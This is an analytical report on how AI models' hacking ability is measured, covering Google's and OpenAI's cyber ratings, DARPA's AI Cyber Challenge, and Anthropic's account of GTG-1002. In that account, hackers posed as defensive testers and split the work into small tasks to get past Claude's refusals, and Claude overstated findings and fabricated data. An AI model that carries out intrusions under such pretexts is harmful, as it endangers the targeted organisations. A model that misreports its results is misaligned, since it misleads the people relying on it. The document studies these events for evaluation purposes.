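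Google pays outside groups to test its models using their own methods. Those who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro used a preview version from May 2025, not the final one. They could switch off safety filters only as far as Google's public developer platform allowed, so the model probably still refused some requests because of its training. They found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro. The testers of Gemini 3 Pro found it faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones. Google considered their findings consistent with its own, but it published summaries without scores and identified the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". A commenter on a post by the blogger Zvi asked why Google hadn't named them, since named testers could at least confirm the basic facts.

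Published government results are too general to show whether a particular model had reached the level that Google defined by expected harm. AISI reported that models in 2025 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This supports Google's finding that ability was rising quickly, but an average across models doesn't show how any one of them compares with Google's level.

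The time between a model's launch and its safety report has also varied widely. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke its commitments to the US government and at an international summit. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April, with a promise that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The full technical report came in June, nearly three months after launch. Gemini 3 Pro's safety report came out in the same month as the model. For Gemini 4 Argon, Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* 13 days after the announcement. That delay matters less than the one in 2025 because Google had begun by releasing the model to a small group of vetted users.

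### A flag that stays up

In 2025 the alert threshold worked as Google designed it, prompting more testing and faster work on safeguards while Google still judged the model to be short of the level. Without a threshold set well below the level, Google might have had to do that work after finishing a dangerous model, or delay the release.

But the flag gives much less information once a model has reached the alert threshold. While models remain below it, Google can reason that a new one is unlikely to reach the level the flag warns about before the next round of tests. After that, only a fresh assessment can show where each new model stands relative to that level. Google used the same phrase, "alert threshold reached", for scores of 6 and 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges, and then for a still stronger model without giving a score.

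Google has kept the flag in place through several models and given a verdict on each, but it has published less evidence for those verdicts as the models have improved. In June 2025 Google thought a model might reach the level within months, yet more than a year later it still judged Gemini 3.6 Flash to be below it. Perhaps the forecast was deliberately cautious, or progress on whole attacks was slower than on single tasks. The new definition may also have made the level harder to reach. Google's rewording had a similar effect on its chemical and biological threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached under the old framework but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach under the new one.

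Google could let readers judge between these explanations, without revealing any challenge, by publishing how many stages of the 13 simulated attacks each model completed and how much help it needed with the rest.

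## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. The rules banned human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August 2025. AI developers supplied model credits and technical support, but DARPA set the tasks and published the results.

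### How the final worked

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. The organisers planted flaws in real projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The main later analysis is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written by members of three finalist teams and the organisers. According to *SoK*, most of the planted flaws were new, handmade variations on past ones, so that models could not have learned the answers in training.

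In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, the systems had to search a whole codebase for flaws, and in the other 32 they had to check a recent change. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole codebase and 6 hours for a change. A system might have to work on eight tasks at once. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

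To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. This is much less than an exploit, because a crash does not give anyone access or control. The systems had the source code and, for every scored task, a harness (a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the software).

A proof earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Systems could earn another point for judging whether a bug report was genuine, and up to 7 for correctly grouping everything they had submitted about the same flaw. The value of a proof or patch fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each task by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct:

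accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team that was right half the time lost only about 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Patches faced a stricter test. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the fourth-placed team's paper, explains that a patch had to stop the crashing inputs found by every team, not just by the team that wrote it. It also had to leave the program's normal functions working, and the organisers checked patches by hand afterwards.

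### DARPA's figures

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. The semifinal figures come from DARPA (2024) and programme manager Carney's presentation of the results in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
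|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities, so older accounts give lower rates of 77% found and 61% patched. Its corrected page still describes 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 68% is the share of all planted vulnerabilities that were patched.

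Most of the improvement since the semifinal was in finding flaws. Better models probably helped, but the teams also had another year to work on their systems, and the rules had changed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before earning points for patching it, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them. Teams also had to adapt their tools to each project separately in the semifinal, while the final used a standard format.

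The 86% is also a combined result for seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 43 flaws, which may include some real flaws as well as planted ones, as the fourth-placed team's total did. The best single system therefore found at most 68% of the planted flaws.

The maintainer of curl, in *AIxCC curl details* (2025), called the flaws planted in his project "rather straight forward". He suspected that many current tools could find them, and that the difficulty was picking them out from everything else such tools report. He had not looked closely at the other projects, where the flaws may have been harder to find.

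The real vulnerabilities are better evidence, because nobody designed them to be found. DARPA counted 18. The teams patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, and none of the six in C programs. Later counts were higher. Zhang, Park and colleagues list 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that outside engineers reproduced 27. But some of the 27 were not security problems by the affected projects' own standards, and Google's automated testing service had already found one of the 27. Woeste does not say how many are left after excluding these.

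DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to Carney, a task is one successful submission, such as a proof, a patch or a correct judgment of a bug report, so different teams' proofs of the same flaw count separately. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws DARPA counted. That is still cheap for security work, but it is more than thirty times DARPA's per-task figure and excludes the cost of two years of engineering.

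### Seven ways to combine the same parts

Nearly all the systems combined language models with fuzzing, a technique much older than today's models. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. The teams differed in how much they relied on each part, as their scores and spending show in Kim and colleagues' report:

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Spent on language models | Total spent |
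|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $700 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Its system, Atlantis, ran many methods side by side, including several fuzzers and eight different patching agents, so that each could catch something the others missed. Trail of Bits won $3 million with Buttercup, which broke the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. The company chose mid-priced models. Theori, which won $1.5 million, gave its models the most freedom. Its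 system, RoboDuck, had them list suspected bugs, discard the unlikely ones and then try to trigger the rest.

### What the language models contributed

Zhang, Park and colleagues tested an ordinary fuzzer on its own, without a language model, on the planted flaws. They gave it about as much computing power as a team might have used. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where an input often has to be a well-formed document before it reaches the faulty code.

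The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that this fuzzer missed, and the study attributes most of the difference to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about a recent code change, which a model could read to work out what input would break the program. Models were also good at writing inputs in complicated formats, which random alteration rarely produces. In Sheng and colleagues' system, even a model's failed attempts were useful, because the fuzzer used them as starting points.

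The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, only two fewer than the winner, with little help from models. It relied on fuzzing and spent about $1,100 on models, which it used mainly to write starting inputs. A software bug made it lose most of its points for patches, so it finished sixth.

Patching depended far more on language models, and every finalist used them for it. Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave the crashing inputs to two simpler patching tools, one of them Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. Each correctly fixed about half of the flaws. But of the patches that passed all the automatic checks, human reviewers judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other tool's to be wrong. Some of these wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The error rates were lower for Team Atlanta's system (16%) and Trail of Bits' (21%).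 The more accurate systems tended to use extra checks, such as testing a patch against several crashing inputs or having a model criticise failed attempts.

Reliability affected the scores even more. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's main machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winner failed silently on every task from one Java project. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a reliable system using only the basic techniques could have finished in the top three.

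The scoreboard therefore ranks whole systems rather than models. A system's result depends on what its model can do with suitable tools, but also on its fuzzers, its checks and whether it keeps running. The same model can look weaker in a system that crashes than in one that filters out its mistakes. Nobody has rerun the finalists' systems with the models removed or swapped, so we can only estimate how much each part contributed.

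The contest also wasn't designed to find the limits of any model. No team used its whole language-model budget, and language models accounted for less than a quarter of total spending. The most-used models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. About 94% of the spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results provide very little evidence about Gemini, which had reached Google's alert threshold that June.

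Such results should still count in a company's cyber rating even if a fuzzer did half the work, because attackers can use fuzzers too. If a model makes an existing tool much more effective, that is part of the danger the rating is meant to measure.

### Why OpenAI's ratings could still be right

At the time of the final, OpenAI treated none of its models as High in cybersecurity, and it first warned in December 2025 that new models might reach that level. Yet systems built partly on its models found most of the planted flaws without human help.

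The rating and the results can both be right, because finding and patching flaws is different from attacking a defended system. One of OpenAI's two examples of High ability is automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and the contest had no such targets. No system had to break into a network, avoid detection or do anything after the first crash. Patching, which could earn three times as many points as proving a flaw, isn't an attacking skill.

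OpenAI's other example, automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, is closer to what the contest tested. The finalists had automated much of the discovery, at least where someone had already provided a harness, but they did not have to exploit anything. Many crashes cannot be used to break into a system, and an expert may need weeks to exploit one that can.

The results show that by mid-2025 a well-built system could do one of the two parts of that example, so OpenAI's rating depended largely on how hard exploitation remained. They don't show that the rating was too low. A public test of exploitation on the same flaws would have been a better check, but DARPA wanted tools for defenders and had good reason not to run one.

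### The released systems in 2026

Finalists had to publish their systems to accept their prizes, and all seven did. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found more than half a year later that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The teams had designed them for the competition's cloud environment, which no longer existed, and Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had released a simpler version or instructions for running their system locally.

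Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, moved its main bug-finding parts to a single 32-core machine. Limited to 24 hours and $50 of language-model use per project, the resulting system found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six. The bug-finding methods needed almost no changes for the move, which suggests that the obstacle was the infrastructure around them.

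According to FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's project, its system has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. DARPA offered another $1.4 million for work on important real-world software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000 of that money, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

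Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not see how the systems would work in their environments, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department. However, it had to build an entirely new system because device software usually comes without source code.

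Cybersecurity Dive described the finalists' tools as far cheaper to run than the largest AI companies' products, but gave no side-by-side test. It quoted Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warning that companies using Claude might spend $50,000 or more without realising it and find only uninformative bugs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a later project with OpenAI, in which dozens of Trail of Bits engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for flaws in open-source software. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. People worked alongside the models, unlike in DARPA's contest, partly so that maintainers would not have to sort real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms.

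## Anthropic's report of state-linked hackers using Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to attack organisations. It published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic verified a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

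### How the campaign ran

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run commands as well as write code. They built software around it that split an attack into small tasks, gave these to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. To get Claude to cooperate, they posed as security firms carrying out defensive tests.

People still made the main decisions, as Anthropic's description of each stage shows:

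| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Mapping a target's systems | Nearly all the work, on several targets at once | Whether to go further |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Nearly all the work | Whether to launch the real attack |
| Spreading through a network | Tested stolen passwords and worked out what they opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
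| Collecting data | Extracted it and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | All the work | No decision reported |

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

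Anthropic also reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were public information. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also make the 80 to 90% figure harder to interpret, because Claude may have done a smaller share of the useful work than of the work overall.

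### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude, including when they sent requests and how many, but not what they did with other tools or other companies' models. It acknowledged that it had "visibility into Claude usage" only. This is a problem for the percentage, because nobody can calculate Claude's share of the work without knowing the total.

Anthropic based its estimate on the campaign's pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it published no formula. At the peak, Claude was handling several operations per second, faster than a person could type. That is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how much each request achieved. Measured by time, Claude's share in the two examples above is between 86% and 99%. None of these measures includes the work of building the framework.

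Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He described less autonomy than the report's executive summary, which said the attack was "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

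Klein also explained why Anthropic blamed China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose.

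The working hours are weak evidence because any hackers could work office hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, also found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they had private ones and the company was likely to catch them. She suggested that they may have wanted the US government to notice. Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

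### The researchers' objections

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the address of an attacker's server, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that defenders could do nothing with the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

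Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This answers the worry that nobody could act on the findings, and means some outsiders could check them. But those outsiders did not publish their conclusions alongside Anthropic's, and the report named no victims for journalists to ask, so the public still had to rely on Anthropic's word that the campaign happened as described.

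Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. She also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable Claude's output was. Anthropic's report partly answers the question about people by listing the points at which they approved the next step, but it doesn't include an error rate or show how often they had to correct Claude.

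Critics also objected that the hackers had done nothing new. Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that security products could already detect them. Anthropic also reported that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source software for testing security, and that their custom work went into connecting these tools to Claude. Familiar tools are reassuring to a defender looking for a new threat, but they alarm Anthropic because other groups can get the same tools and may soon be able to run similar campaigns.

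For a cyber rating, Anthropic's argument is stronger. A model can reach OpenAI's High rating with familiar attacks, so the lack of novelty would count only against a Critical rating.

Some critics suspected that the report was a sales pitch. The security researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff", and Anthropic did use it to recommend AI for cyber defence. However, Anthropic was also telling customers and governments that spies had used its product to break into companies and government agencies, which could hurt its reputation. The Hacker News pointed out that OpenAI and Google had also disclosed attacks involving ChatGPT and Gemini in the previous two months.

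### How the catalogues recorded it

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, gave the campaign its own entry. The entry describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. It lists more than two dozen techniques, most of them ordinary steps in an intrusion, such as scanning a network or logging in with a stolen password.

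MITRE's entry doesn't confirm that the campaign took place as Anthropic described it. MITRE cites the same single reference for every technique, and its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. Malpedia, a catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists GTG-1002 with Anthropic as the source. The AI Incident Database uses "reportedly" in its title for the incident and also stores critical coverage, such as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). All three catalogues probably rely on Anthropic for their accounts of the campaign.

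Details can also change when others repeat them. Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of breaches, but CyberScoop's article began by saying that the company claimed at least 30, and MITRE's summary could give the impression that the hackers stole data from all 30 or so organisations.

### What the campaign shows about Claude's ability

If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign proves that people using Claude could break into real organisations, which no puzzle or simulated network can prove. It doesn't show how much Claude helped, because we don't know what the same hackers would have achieved without it.

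Anthropic's figures imply that Claude cut the human effort roughly fivefold if it did 80% of the work, and tenfold if it did 90%. Klein similarly estimated that the operation would otherwise have taken about ten people. A saving of that size would come close to the tenfold reduction that Google's cyber level required until September 2025. But these estimates leave out the effort of building the framework, and Klein's doesn't specify what tools the ten people would have used. If ordinary automation could have replaced half of them, Claude's own contribution was much smaller.

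An attacker also doesn't need to be very reliable to succeed against a few targets. If a method works against one organisation in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it on 30 organisations has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). Attackers can also move on from difficult targets, whereas a test of ability against hardened targets has to count the failures. Anthropic did not say how well defended the breached organisations were.

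The hackers' results overstate what Claude could have done alone, because skilled people chose the targets, built the framework and caught Claude's mistakes. But the hackers also had to disguise their purpose and split up the work to avoid refusals, so a test with the safeguards off might have shown greater ability.

It is hard to say whether the campaign contradicted Anthropic's own judgment of its models. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so the models had no formal cyber rating. The report doesn't name the version of Claude that the hackers used or mention any earlier assessment of its hacking ability. Anthropic responded by banning accounts, improving the classifiers that detect cyber misuse and working on earlier detection, but the report announces no new assessment of the model itself.

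The Claude models available in mid-September predated Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still failed many of Cybench's capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. The model used in the campaign therefore probably couldn't solve every published puzzle, yet it helped people break into major companies. This makes low CTF scores weaker evidence that a model is safe, because many real targets are not hardened and a skilled operator can make up for some of the model's failures.

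CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work is some independent evidence that such a system was feasible, which makes Anthropic's account more plausible but can't confirm what GTG-1002 did.

### The method spreads

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated was now working the way GTG-1002 had. Anyone could also download frameworks with much of the functionality GTG-1002 had built for itself, so the part Klein had called the hardest was becoming much easier to obtain.

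The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases include the following:

| Group | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Reach | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage operators | More than 20 organisations targeted | Rebuilt malware when security products detected it |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective | Data on about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts | Nearly all the work in one large theft |
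| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Helped build attack tools and a search engine for stolen personal data |

Anthropic assessed uplift, its term for the extra harm attackers could do because they had AI, in terms of speed, scale and depth. In one case, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. One person ran the hacktivist campaign alone, which Anthropic believes would previously have required a team. These comparisons are Anthropic's judgments, since nobody ran the same campaigns without AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

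According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and most relied on methods such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched software. However, a familiar technique can still exploit an unknown flaw. GTG-10007 found several zero-days in security software and confirmed them in its own lab. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen more possible zero-days in a month. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites.

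These findings come closer to OpenAI's definitions than anything in the 2025 report, because the groups had automated part of the search for useful vulnerabilities. But Anthropic called the dozen or so candidates only "possible" zero-days and did not report that the software's makers had confirmed them.

Anthropic cautioned that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It added that more autonomous attacks were not necessarily more harmful, because a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. A company that looks only for full automation could therefore miss some of the worst misuse.

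The attackers in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it said that safeguards greatly reduced Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work. This is encouraging, but the report would not include attackers whom Anthropic failed to notice. The cases are also evidence about models below Anthropic's best. One group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

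Anthropic answered some of the earlier criticism by publishing indicators of compromise for several groups. Outsiders had also seen parts of the activity. Microsoft had described one of GTG-20006's methods of theft in July 2026, and Anthropic said its attribution matched public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. These claims have better support than Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002 did in November 2025, but the evidence doesn't verify how much of the work Claude did.

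### Government warnings in late 2026

Government agencies then reported the same trend from the victims' side. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of this software, together with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones.

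The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that AI-driven attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than attacks by people without AI tools, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

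Three weeks earlier, British officials had given a slightly different picture. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping companies find far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements may be compatible, because attackers can get in through a forgotten password or an unprotected service without using the newly found flaws. Neither account gives the number of incidents, so it is hard to tell how large the rise was.

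On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running such campaigns around the world since at least October. The FBI now uses "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The bureau described "largely automated" attacks and published a long list of indicators, which Anthropic had not done for GTG-1002.

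The warning gave no count of incidents and named no victims, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, including some at federal agencies, but it didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. Like the NCSC, CISA found that AI had changed the pace of attacks but not the techniques.

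Security companies have given more precise figures about ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026 that features heavily in the FBI's warnings. Microsoft said that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX while trying to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts, and that several of the attacks had gained privileged access in under three hours. CrowdStrike linked another China-based group to a campaign against more than 200 organisations. The attackers planted malware at nine of them, which is less than 5% of the targets but still a lot for one campaign.

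Government agencies and rival firms have now described similar attacks, which makes it much harder to dismiss Anthropic's 2025 account as marketing. Their reports are less useful for checking any company's cyber rating. ARTEX is a framework that needs a model to run it, so an outsider who knows only that an attacker used ARTEX can't tell which model the attacker used with it, or whether that model's developer had rated it correctly.

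Misuse can also lag well behind what the best models can do. A week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. Both posts can be right, because attackers have little reason to pay for the strongest model or look for a new way in while a cheap model and an old password still work.

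## OpenAI's December 2025 warning and its first "High" models

On 10 December 2025, four weeks after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, OpenAI warned that its next models might be good enough at hacking to reach its High level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cited the company's capture-the-flag (CTF) tests, on which GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. That month AISI, which independently tracks models' hacking skills, concluded that those skills were improving considerably faster than it had estimated in November.

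### What the warning said

OpenAI had already given a shorter version of the warning on 18 November in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model. OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". In December it added a plan to train models to refuse clear abuse, monitor how people used them, pay outside experts to attack its defences, and give vetted defenders access to abilities that it withheld from others.

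OpenAI did not say when it expected the first High model. Axios pointed out that the company had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and released a model rated High in that area a month later.

The December post also describes High differently from the Preparedness Framework. In the post, a High model can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework's examples involve automating attacks, and the targets need only be "reasonably hardened". The post therefore sets a higher standard for exploits but a lower one for helping human hackers. OpenAI kept using the framework's wording in later ratings, so the post probably didn't change the threshold.

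Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the company issued the warning mainly because models could now work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. He said any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". If so, a model could improve a great deal on undefended puzzles without getting much closer to High.

### How the score rose from 27% to 76%

OpenAI's test used public CTF challenges that the company's in-house expert judged to need professional-level skill. Each one required the model to chain at least two exploitation steps and could not be solved just by copying a textbook example. As in Cybench, the model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12).

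OpenAI considered a technique it calls compaction one of the main causes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's better scores. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce a lot of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to condense its earlier work when the window fills up and then carry on. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in these tests.

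Irregular, the hired evaluator, found no improvement at all. It gave both models a set of private challenges:

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular had access to compaction but not enough time to experiment with it extensively. That may explain why the score on OpenAI's puzzles nearly tripled while Irregular's results stayed flat. METR tested the same model on software tasks and found only a modest gain over GPT-5. In the time METR had, compaction did not make a significant difference.

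The rise from 27% to 76% is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's underlying skill grew in three months. It may reflect the danger more accurately, because attackers who use OpenAI's product also get compaction.

### Why the November model stayed below High

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid detection. OpenAI tests the first skill with its CTFs, the second with a cyber range, and the third with CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications without seeing their source code or being told what the flaw is.

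GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's threshold for a potentially High model on CVE-Bench because it still made occasional mistakes. OpenAI considers even occasional mistakes incompatible with large-scale attacks if they form a pattern. The model also fell short of the threshold on the CTFs, where it scored the 76% that OpenAI cited in its warning. On the cyber range, it passed six of the eight scenarios for which OpenAI gave a result.

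OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. Irregular, whose findings supported that recommendation, judged that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and saw no sign that it could automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. But the advisory group also asked for harder tests and better efforts to draw out models' full ability in outside tests. It suggested considering whether cyber harm could arise in ways that the framework's two examples of High don't cover.

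Eight days after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex. The company was planning as though each new model could reach High, but it again rated the new one below that level. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the model had the company's best CTF score so far but was not consistent enough for a High rating.

### The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI calls the passing scores "canary thresholds". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it rated the model High as a precaution. It had used much the same reasoning for biological risks when it released GPT-5 the previous August.

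Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful. He wrote on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release. Anyone who read only his post would think OpenAI had shown the model to be High.

GPT-5.3-Codex had the same CTF score as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, so its High rating depended on the other two tests. On CVE-Bench, it scored 90%, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges and gave GPT-5.3-Codex three attempts at each, or 102 in all. If GPT-5.2-Codex had the same number, the newer model succeeded about three more times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is more consistent, even though OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High for lack of consistency and uses CVE-Bench to test for it.

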